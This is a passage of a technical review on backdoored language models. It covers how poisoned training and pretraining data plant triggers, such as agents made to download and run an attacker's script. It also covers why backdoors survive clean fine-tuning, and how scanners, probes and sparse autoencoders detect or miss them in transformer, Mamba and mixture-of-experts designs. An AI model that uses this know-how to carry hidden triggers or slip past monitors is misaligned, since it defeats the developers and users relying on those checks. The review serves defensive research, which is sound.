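Another 3,100 updates of supervised training on the same records reduced the 7B model's rate only from 20 to 17 percent. Continuing with unseen records reduced it to 2 percent. However, those records came from failed attempts at tasks, so it is unclear whether their novelty or their content made the difference.

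The division of records between attacker and developer also had a large effect. With an earlier division, attack success after supervised training was 40 percent instead of 20 in the 7B model, and 49 percent instead of 8 in the 3B model, so the smaller model kept more of its backdoor than the larger one instead of less. The earlier division allowed the two sides to share tasks, although only two complete records appeared in both sets.

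Planting the backdoor in the 30B model reduced the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7 to 6.7 percent, so a developer who compared the backdoored model with the original would probably reject it.

### What makes a backdoor survive

Zhan and colleagues explain survival by estimating what one step of clean training does to the backdoor. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is very likely to produce the attacker's output after the trigger. Let g be the gradient of L, and c the gradient of the loss on clean data. A clean training step with learning rate η then changes L by about

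ΔL ≈ −η (g · c)

If g = (2, 1), c = (−3, 1) and η = 0.01, then g · c = −5 and the backdoor loss rises by 0.05, so the backdoor weakens. If g · c is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step does not change the backdoor.

A backdoor should therefore be more likely to survive if it has high strength, meaning a low backdoor loss at the start, and high compatibility, meaning a high value of g · c divided by the length of g. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a backdoored model that differed mainly in one of these properties. When compatibility was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23 percent after supervised training and the strongest kept up to 95 percent. Survival also increased with compatibility, though less regularly. The formula holds only for a single small step, and the researchers could not vary one property without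 slightly changing the other.

Backdoors with the same success rate before clean training can differ in strength. All three agents in the table started at 100 percent, but the backdoor loss was about four times as high in the 3B model as in the 7B model, which kept more of its backdoor. Two architectures could also start at 100 percent and differ in persistence only because the attacker had trained one backdoor more thoroughly. A fair comparison should match both the success rate and the loss at the start.

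Architecture might matter because it affects which parameters contribute to g · c. This product is a sum over all parameters, and a parameter contributes only if both of its gradients are nonzero. An expert that never processes clean tokens contributes nothing, so a backdoor there could survive. In a dense transformer, clean text trains almost every parameter, but the per-parameter products can still cancel out or be very small.

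### Training only part of the network

Developers often freeze most of a large model and train only a small part, to save memory. Frozen parameters drop out of the sum:

ΔL ≈ −η Σ gⱼcⱼ, summed over the trained parameters j

Later training doesn't change frozen parameters, so whatever they contribute to a backdoor remains, regardless of architecture. This makes studies of persistence hard to compare, because a backdoor may survive in one model and not in another only because the researchers trained different parts.

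LoRA, the most common method of this kind, adds the product of two thin matrices A and B, multiplied by a scaling factor s, to each frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + sBA

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and thin matrices of width 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors with two kinds of trigger in three transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. They then trained the models on clean data for three classification tasks, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Every backdoor started with a success rate above 95 percent. Over the 18 combinations of model, trigger and task, the rate after LoRA averaged 98 percent and never fell below 84. After full fine-tuning, it averaged 63 percent and ranged from 9 to 100. On one sentiment task, a trigger sentence still worked 87 percent of the time in RoBERTa after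 LoRA, but only 9 percent after full fine-tuning.

*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a similar contrast for LLaMA. LoRA and three methods that train only added prompts left the attack's success rate at 100 percent, while full fine-tuning reduced it to 14.19 percent. Luong and Chen give the same figure for full fine-tuning, so the two papers probably share one measurement. The 2024 paper also reports that backdoors survived better when the attacker had used the same dataset as the developer.

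Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's failure to the small size of its changes. For a linear classifier, they prove that the correct label wins on triggered inputs once the scaling factor s exceeds

s* = (b / e) × (σ_W / σ_BA)

Here σ_W and σ_BA are the largest singular values of the two matrices, which are the most each matrix can stretch a vector. The number b measures how strongly the original weights favor the attacker's label on triggered inputs, and e measures how much the added weights support the correct label, minus how much the trigger disturbs that support. If b = 0.5, e = 0.25, σ_W = 20 and σ_BA = 1, the threshold is 40. In a test on LLaMA, Luong and Chen increased s after training. Attack success stayed near its maximum, then dropped sharply. At a scaling factor of 128, clean accuracy also fell.

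The proof concerns a weight matrix and a small addition to it, not attention, so the same reasoning should apply to the matrices in a Mamba layer or an expert. If researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model with LoRA and a transformer in full, the Mamba model would probably keep more of its backdoor, and they could easily mistake the difference for an effect of architecture.

Freezing the router of a mixture of experts could have a similar effect. Nobody seems to have tested this on its own, so what follows is inference. If the router is frozen, a triggered token whose vector hasn't changed will reach the same experts as before, whereas a router that is trained further might send it elsewhere. In Mamba, freezing the parameters that set the step sizes would preserve the rule that determines whether each layer stores or ignores the trigger. A developer who wants to remove a possible backdoor should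 therefore train these parts too, although that does not guarantee success.

Full fine-tuning was unreliable in these experiments as well. On a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, it left a success rate of at least 98 percent for every model and trigger. Over all 18 combinations, its results have a standard deviation of 37 points, which gives a rough size for the yardstick. Suppose a study fine-tuned n models of each architecture, with settings chosen at random from a range this varied. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

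37 × √(2/n)

With three models of each architecture, the standard error of the gap between architectures is 30 points, so a gap of 40 points could be chance. For a gap of 20 points to be twice the standard error, the study would need 27 models of each architecture. Using the same tasks and triggers for both architectures would reduce that number considerably, because much of the variation comes from the task.

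### Poison that enters during pretraining

In the experiments above, the attacker trained the model directly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume the attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data, for example by posting them on the web. They trained Qwen3 models, which are dense transformers, from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1 percent of them poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of training on clean data: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. This produced an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script that the attacker controls.

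Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One is a rare string that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The other is a company's name in a file path, which can turn up on the victim's computer without the attacker's help. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. The table shows the results after all three clean stages, at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent.

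| Attack success in 32 attempts (%) | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The measure makes these rates look high beside those of Zhan and colleagues, who allowed only one attempt. If an agent issues the command with probability p on each attempt, it does so at least once in 32 attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)³², which is about 93 percent when p is only 8 percent. The result for the largest model would fit an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 8 to 93 percent. The measure is reasonable for judging danger, because an attacker who gets many chances needs only one success, but it can't be compared with success rates for single attempts.

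Clean supervised training raised attack success, the opposite of its effect in Zhan and colleagues' agents. Attack success was low straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use, and the backdoor appeared once supervised training taught them that format. In the largest model, the path trigger then worked on 92.0 percent of prompts, and on 91.3 and 92.7 percent after the two later stages. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have missed most of the danger. Because the starting rate is so low, dividing later rates by it isn't a useful measure of persistence here.

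The form of the poisoned documents mattered more than any later stage of training. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent obeys the trigger, while others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. In the largest model, the path trigger reached 3.2 percent with the first kind and 92.7 percent with the second. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a response pattern but doesn't correct what the model has learned as fact.

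Random variation was also large. The 10.5 percent figure for the rare string is an average over three training runs, one of which gave 20.0 percent, so the other two must have averaged less than 6 percent. All three runs used the same architecture, size and poisoning rate.

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string and one run at each lower rate. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the final agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. A backdoor that must issue a specific command and survive three further stages of training seems to need far more poisoned documents, at least in models of this size.

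The rise with model size matches Anthropic's finding on safety training. The Llama replication gave weak evidence in the opposite direction, and neither result extends beyond dense transformers. Poisoning a small Mamba model's pretraining data in the same way could show whether supervised training also brings out its backdoor.

### Comparisons between architectures

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) seems to be the only paper that directly compares backdoor persistence in a recurrent model and a transformer. It studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending it updates. The attacker controls a few devices and uploads poisoned updates for 40 rounds, then stops while the other devices continue. In a next-word prediction task, the backdoor remained much stronger in GPT-2, a transformer with 120 million parameters, than in a small two-layer LSTM.

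Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-2's greater capacity, not to attention. The attack also began at different points in training, in round 0 for GPT-2 and round 2,000 for the LSTM. GPT-2 was more accurate at the task from the start, at 28.7 percent compared with 16.7 percent for the LSTM.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many rounds passed after the attacker stopped before the success rate of the LSTM's backdoor fell below 50 percent. With the standard attack, this took from 11 to 159 rounds, depending on the trigger and on how long the attacker had taken part. The result of a comparison based on one trigger and one length of attack could therefore depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

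The agent study has the closest comparison between a mixture of experts and a dense model. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. With the trigger at a random point, its backdoor had a success rate of 7 percent after supervised training, compared with 8 percent in the dense 3B model. But the two models come from different generations and had different skills before the attack, so the similar rates don't show that routing has no effect. Results for the 3B model also differed by 41 points between the two divisions of the data, and a difference that large could hide a substantial effect of routing.

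Results from single architectures don't settle the question either. The BadMoE backdoor survived clean fine-tuning in Mixtral, but fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor from a patch-based mixture of experts for images. BadScan persists because it alters program code. Lee and colleagues found a 64-point gap between Vim and MambaOut, but it concerns how easily a model learns a backdoor, and a model that learns one easily may also lose it easily.

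No one seems to have planted a backdoor in a Mamba, RWKV or hybrid language model and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. It also seems that no one has compared backdoor persistence in a mixture-of-experts model and a matched dense model, or poisoned the pretraining of any of these designs and tracked the backdoor through later training. Claims that sleeper behavior lasts longer in one of these designs are therefore still predictions.

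Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, the matched pair used in the hidden state poisoning tests, would suit a first experiment. Researchers could plant the same backdoors in both models, using several triggers and optimizers, and train until the backdoor losses matched. They could then train all the weights of both on the same clean text, measuring attack success throughout and continuing long enough to see whether a backdoor returns.

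The length of the clean texts used for fine-tuning might matter especially for Mamba. Short texts provide little training signal to change how a model retains information over thousands of tokens. Fine-tuning on short texts might therefore remove the response to a nearby trigger but leave the response to a distant one, so the experiment should test both distances and include long documents in the clean data.

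## What each architecture lets a defender see

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so a developer who doesn't know a model's full history has to look for one directly. A scanner examines a finished model before release, usually without any text that contains the trigger. A monitor runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when an input seems to activate a backdoor. The attacker's input gives the monitor the trigger, but the monitor must respond before the model does harm.

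The signals that a scanner or monitor can read depend on the architecture.

| Signal | Transformer | Mamba | Hybrid | Transformer with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Residual stream | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attention weights | yes | no | in some layers | yes |
| Recurrent hidden state | no | yes | in some layers | no |
| Router choices | no | no | only if it has experts | yes |

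The residual stream is the vector that a model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. A detector that uses only this vector or the output probabilities could run on any of these designs. Other detectors depend on the architecture. The audits of expert outputs in BadMoE models need a model with experts, and SpectralGuard needs one with a decaying state. CLASP avoids needing a decaying state in the defended model by running its own Mamba over the text.

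### A pattern in the attention weights

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented detector that uses attention, a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner samples text from the model, looks for fragments that recur, and checks whether any of them affects the model as a trigger would.

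One effect it checks for is a pattern in the attention weights. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the weights fill a triangle when laid out in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it attends to. When the text began with a trigger followed by the user's request, the trigger's tokens in backdoored models attended to one another, but the request's tokens hardly attended to the trigger. The block of the grid connecting the request to the trigger was therefore nearly empty, which left two smaller triangles.

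The scanner measures how empty that block is. For a suspected trigger of X tokens in a text of N tokens, it computes

average attention = Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / ((N − X) X)

where i runs over the tokens of the request, j runs over those of the suspected trigger, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention weight averaged over all heads (parallel attention computations) in a range of layers. A low value is suspicious. With two trigger tokens and three request tokens, there are six weights to average. If each is 0.15, the average is 0.15. If the model processes the trigger separately, it might be 0.01.

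The pattern was clearest in models that respond to the trigger by repeating one fixed sentence, since that output doesn't depend on the request. It was weaker in models that write insecure code after the trigger, because the code still depends on the request. The trigger can still affect the output when average attention to it is low. A few tokens just before the answer could attend to it strongly without raising the average much, and the tokens of the answer can attend to it directly.

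The pattern may not hold even for all transformers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in backdoored BERT models concentrates on the trigger, which seems to be the reverse. The two findings may be compatible, because BERT's tokens can attend in both directions and the two studies averaged the attention weights differently. But a detector tuned to one pattern could miss the other. In BERT, the concentration also appeared only when the input contained the trigger, so inspecting attention on clean text would not have revealed it.

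### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored transformers with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that produce a fixed sentence and five of the six that write insecure code. In three of the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the scanner ranked a piece of the attacker's output above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates.

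None of 13 clean models set off an alarm, although one came close to the threshold. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. Even a 5 percent rate would produce 500 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 clean models. The 13 models were tested only for fixed outputs, so the false alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

The scanner needs less information than most, but it still depends on some assumption about the attacker's goal, despite the claim that it needs none. To decide whether a suspected trigger works, the defender has to choose what change in behavior to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the answers to different questions became when the backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and how often the code had security flaws when it produced insecure code. They also gave the attention measure three times as much weight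 for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several settings.

The high share of poisoned examples probably helped. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-sentence task contained the trigger. On average, so did 42 to 95 percent of the sampled texts, depending on the model and task. A model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens of other text might reproduce them far less often.

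Memorization is also less useful when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and can miss other kinds of backdoor.

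### What Mamba offers instead of attention weights

A pure state space model has no attention weights, so the double triangle has no direct equivalent. The closest substitute comes from expanding the state update. If the output at token t is Cₜhₜ, the contribution of an earlier token j to it is

Cₜ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ xⱼ

Everything in front of xⱼ acts as a weight on that token. A defender could compute these weights and average them over the same block of the grid, but the result would be harder to interpret. The weights can be negative and don't add up to 1. The decay factors also make them shrink with distance in a clean model, whether or not a token belongs to a trigger.

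A low weight could also have two causes. The decay factors may have erased the trigger from that layer's state, so it can no longer affect the output through that layer. Or the state may still hold the trigger while Cₜ keeps it out of the layer's output until the answer begins. Only the second case resembles the pattern in transformers. To tell the cases apart, a defender would have to separate the effect of the decay factors from that of Cₜ, or compare the suspected trigger with harmless text in the same position. No published study appears to have tried either.

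The rest of the scanner doesn't depend on attention. It uses the randomness of the output, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. A model that considers eight words equally likely has an entropy of 3 bits. If a trigger makes one word 99 percent likely and leaves 1 percent for another, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The scanner also measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes after the suspected trigger. Both measures need only output probabilities, which Mamba provides as well.

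A version without the attention measure should therefore run on Mamba, but its detection rate is hard to predict. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report results with any of the three measures removed, so the attention measure could account for much of the scanner's success or very little. Running the reduced scanner on their 47 transformers would be an easy first step, before anyone plants backdoors in Mamba models to test it there.

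For hybrids, the defender could apply the attention measure to the attention layers, which are one in eight of Jamba's layers. Mixtral has attention in every layer, so the full scanner should run on it. Mixtures of experts might even reproduce poisoned examples more readily than dense models, because they overfit more to repeated data, but that too is untested.

### Probes on the residual stream

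Three months after the *Sleeper Agents* paper raised the question of how to catch such models, an April 2024 post, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, described a very simple monitor. The researchers gave a backdoored model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

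d = h(dangerous answer) − h(safe answer)

The monitor's score for a new prompt is the dot product of d with the prompt's vector. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. Neither text contains the trigger or an example of the bad behavior.

A monitor built from one pair of texts reached an AUROC of 99.3 percent on a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. The monitor also gave low scores to prompts that contained the trigger but didn't ask for code, which the model answers normally, so it was responding to the coming behavior and not just the year. The same method worked on all the sleeper models that Anthropic tried, and it found no similar separation between prompts in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

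The result may be due more to these models than to the method. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3 percent. In some layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many methods would have found it. Anthropic warns that the way the researchers planted the backdoor may have made the signal this strong.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines transformers with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that were backdoored during pretraining to switch to another language after a trigger. The attention heads that the trigger activates overlap substantially with those that represent the output language in ordinary text, so a defender who searches for parts of the network that serve only the backdoor may find none. This finding doesn't settle whether poisoned pretraining also weakens the signal that a simple probe reads.

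A defender can build this kind of probe and set its alarm threshold without triggered text. However, the probe reveals a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it can monitor a model in use but can't scan it for backdoors beforehand.

### The same probes on a recurrent model

The closest test on a recurrent language model is in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* by Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024). They fine-tuned a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion, to answer questions wrongly when a certain name appeared in the prompt and correctly when another name did. This behavior resembles a backdoor triggered by the first name. Both models were pretrained on the same dataset, and a separate copy of each was fine-tuned for each of 11 tasks.

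The researchers trained probes to read the correct answer from the residual stream on easy questions with the harmless name. They then applied the probes to hard questions with the other name, where the model's output was supposed to be wrong. A high AUROC means the correct answer is still readable inside the model.

They also built an anomaly detector, which is closer to what a defender needs because it uses no examples with the trigger name. It collects the probe outputs from all layers into a vector x for each question, and measures how far x lies from the easy, harmless questions:

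distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average vector for those questions, and Σ describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. For example, if the vectors were single numbers with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 would have a distance of 4. The table gives AUROC for the method that compares average activations. The averages over groups of tasks are calculated from the published results.

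| | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, all 11 tasks | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Probe, science questions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Probe, other 10 tasks | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Anomaly detector, all 11 tasks | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Anomaly detector, 7 tasks easiest for the transformer | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Anomaly detector, other 4 tasks | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The probes work about equally well on both architectures. Mamba's small advantage comes almost entirely from one task.

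The anomaly detector's averages are also close, but its results on some tasks differ more. On seven tasks, it separated marked questions from the rest almost perfectly in the transformer, while its AUROC on the same tasks in Mamba never exceeded 0.97. Choosing the tasks by the transformer's results favors the transformer somewhat, but the gap could still matter in practice. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 1 percent false alarms would catch about 96 percent of marked questions at an AUROC of 0.998, but only about 30 percent at 0.90.

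Architecture is one possible cause. Another is that one model may have learned the wrong answers better than the other, since fine-tuning used the same general method on different networks. The detector might also respond partly to the name itself. Running it on the original models, which were not fine-tuned to treat the two names differently, would show how much.

These probes read Mamba's residual stream and not its hidden state, so they don't show whether a defender can find a trigger in the recurrent memory. The difference matters when the model reads a trigger well before acting on it. Suppose a layer's state is (3, 5), where the second number records the trigger. If the current token's C is (1, 0), the layer outputs 3, which shows no sign of the trigger. If a later token's C is (0, 1), the layer outputs 5 and the trigger takes effect. A probe on the state could detect the trigger at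 the first of these tokens, but a probe on the layer's output could do so only at the second, unless it had already detected the trigger when the model read it.

Indirect evidence suggests that the state holds usable information about behavior. Paulo and colleagues computed the difference between average states for opposite behaviors in Mamba and in RWKV, another recurrent design, and added it to each model's state as it ran. This shifted the models' answers, and in RWKV it could change the language or mood of a story. They did not test RWKV on the wrong-answer tasks. A next experiment could train separate probes on the state and residual stream of one backdoored Mamba model and compare how soon after the trigger each probe raises an alarm.

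### Comparing a model with its original

A defender with a trusted copy of the model from before fine-tuning can examine what fine-tuning changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways to do this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing.

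One version, called a crosscoder, receives the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model side by side. The other receives only the difference between them:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(original)

Kumar planted a backdoor in SmolLM2, a transformer with 360 million parameters, so that it wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave a certain year. The poisoning rate was 40 percent. The evaluation set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them triggered. For each feature, the test counted the 5 percent of prompts with the strongest response as flagged, and then calculated

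score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

In one middle layer, the best feature from the difference version scored 0.40 after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best crosscoder feature in that layer scored 0.01 after LoRA and 0.00 after full fine-tuning. No crosscoder feature scored above 0.235 in any layer.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. The threshold flags only the 5% of prompts with the strongest responses, or 125 of 2,500, so even a perfect feature can flag only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, its F1 is 0.40. The score therefore shows that the 125 strongest responses all came from triggered prompts, but not how the feature responds to the other 375 triggered prompts. Kumar acknowledges this effect of the threshold and that a newer kind of crosscoder might do better.

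Choosing the feature is the larger obstacle for a defender. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Without those labels, a defender would have to inspect thousands of features, many of which reflect harmless effects of fine-tuning. The method also requires the original model, but *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover triggers, assumes that defenders often have neither a clean reference model nor matched clean and poisoned data.

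A feature that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily give the defender a way to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the response, but removing certain features of the residual stream did suppress it. A monitor can use either kind of feature, but removing the backdoor requires features that control the response.

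A defender may be able to train the autoencoder without triggered text. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a 33-million-parameter sleeper model in which features interact unusually strongly on trigger tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text. As with probes, the signal appears only when someone runs triggered text through the model.

The subtraction does not depend on attention. A defender could apply it to a Mamba or mixture-of-experts model and its fine-tuned version, provided the two versions have the same dimensions. In a Mamba model, the defender could also subtract the hidden states. However, all the sparse autoencoder results here come from transformers, so it is unknown whether the differences would be as easy to isolate in other architectures.

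### Does a successful backdoor have to be visible?

Some newer models do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of words. After each step, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, and it produces text only for the answer. A monitor that checks written reasoning cannot inspect these steps. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) planted backdoors in such models, which ranged from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The attack assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the resulting model. In the main tests, on the tasks used in training, the trigger changed at least 99 percent of otherwise correct answers to the attacker's answer.

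Parekh often calls these vectors hidden states, but the models are transformers and have no fixed-size recurrent memory. The study includes a proposition about any model with a linear readout, where each possible answer's score is the dot product of a fixed vector with the model's final vector. Mamba and Mixtral also compute their outputs this way, so the argument would cover them too.

The proposition says that if a backdoor works on at least one triggered input, and the model still answers at least one clean input correctly, then a certain direction separates a triggered vector from a clean one. The reason is simple. Let w* be the readout vector for the attacker's answer and w the one for the normal answer, and define

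v = w* − w

If the model gives the attacker's answer for a triggered vector a, then w* · a is larger than w · a, so v · a is positive. If it gives the normal answer for a clean vector b, then v · b is negative. A threshold at zero on the product with v therefore separates the two vectors.

The guarantee requires that the model choose the answer with the highest score and that the defender look at the vector from which the readout computes those scores. It also requires a clean input whose correct answer is the one that the backdoor replaces. It covers one such pair of triggered and clean inputs, not all of them.

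This gives a defender little. For example, suppose a film review classifier has readout vectors (1, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1) for "negative", and the trigger makes it call any review positive. The direction v is then (1, −1).

| Review | Final vector | v · vector | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with trigger | (3, 1) | 2 | positive |
| Negative, clean | (1, 3) | −2 | negative |
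| Positive, clean | (4, 1) | 3 | positive |

The threshold separates the first two reviews, as the proposition implies. But it puts the clean positive review on the same side as the triggered one, because v only indicates which answer the model is about to give, which a defender could learn by reading the answer.

In the experiments, the separation between triggered and clean inputs was much stronger than the proposition guarantees. A linear probe trained on labeled examples distinguished the two with an AUROC of 1.00, even after Parekh trained a model to reduce the difference.

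| What the defender has | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled triggered and clean inputs | Linear probe | 1.000 |
| Samples of both kinds of input | Main directions of variation | 0.999 |
| Samples of both kinds of input | Sparse autoencoder | 0.993 |
| Samples of both kinds of input | Clustering | 0.978 |
| No knowledge of the trigger | Readout direction | 0.472 |
| No knowledge of the trigger | Clustering | 0.086 |
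| No knowledge of the trigger | Distance from the average | 0.001 |

The figures for defenders with samples of both kinds come from the reasoning step where each method worked best. At the last step, the sparse autoencoder's AUROC was only 0.317.

The AUROCs in the last two rows of the table are far below chance, which is 0.5, although Parekh describes them as near chance. An AUROC of 0.001 means that almost every triggered input looked less suspicious than almost every clean one, so reversing the score would give 0.999. Reversing the clustering score would give 0.914. Both scores therefore separate triggered inputs from clean ones, but in the opposite direction from the one expected, possibly because the attack makes triggered vectors crowd together.

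A defender without triggered examples can't tell in advance whether triggered inputs will be unusually close to the average or unusually far from it. An alarm that flags both might solve this, but it would need testing on several models. In the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, a clustering method had an AUROC of 0.555, which is close to chance, so reversing the score wouldn't have helped.

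The proposition therefore doesn't solve the problem of finding an unknown backdoor. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### Findings of the TrojAI program

Most detection studies test one or two architectures. The US government's TrojAI program, which started in 2020, ran a long series of competitions in which research teams had to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The models ranged from image classifiers to large language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what affected the detectors' performance.

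The program's findings suggest that a detector built for one kind of model may not work on another. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on images often fail on text, and that adapting them took the teams significant work. They attribute this to differences in both the data and the structure of the models, so the finding doesn't show how much architecture matters when the task stays the same.

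Methods that look for statistical irregularities in the weights are fast because they don't have to run the model. They work best on small models and with a reference set of other models, and their effectiveness drops sharply on large, complex architectures. Methods that reconstruct the trigger did better as models grew, but they needed much more computation. The report calls traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

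Detectors need reference models, which puts defenders of newer architectures at a practical disadvantage. Public collections contain many backdoored and clean transformers for calibrating a detector. For Mamba or a hybrid, a defender would probably have to train such a collection, with several triggers, sizes and training methods, before knowing what false alarm rate to expect.
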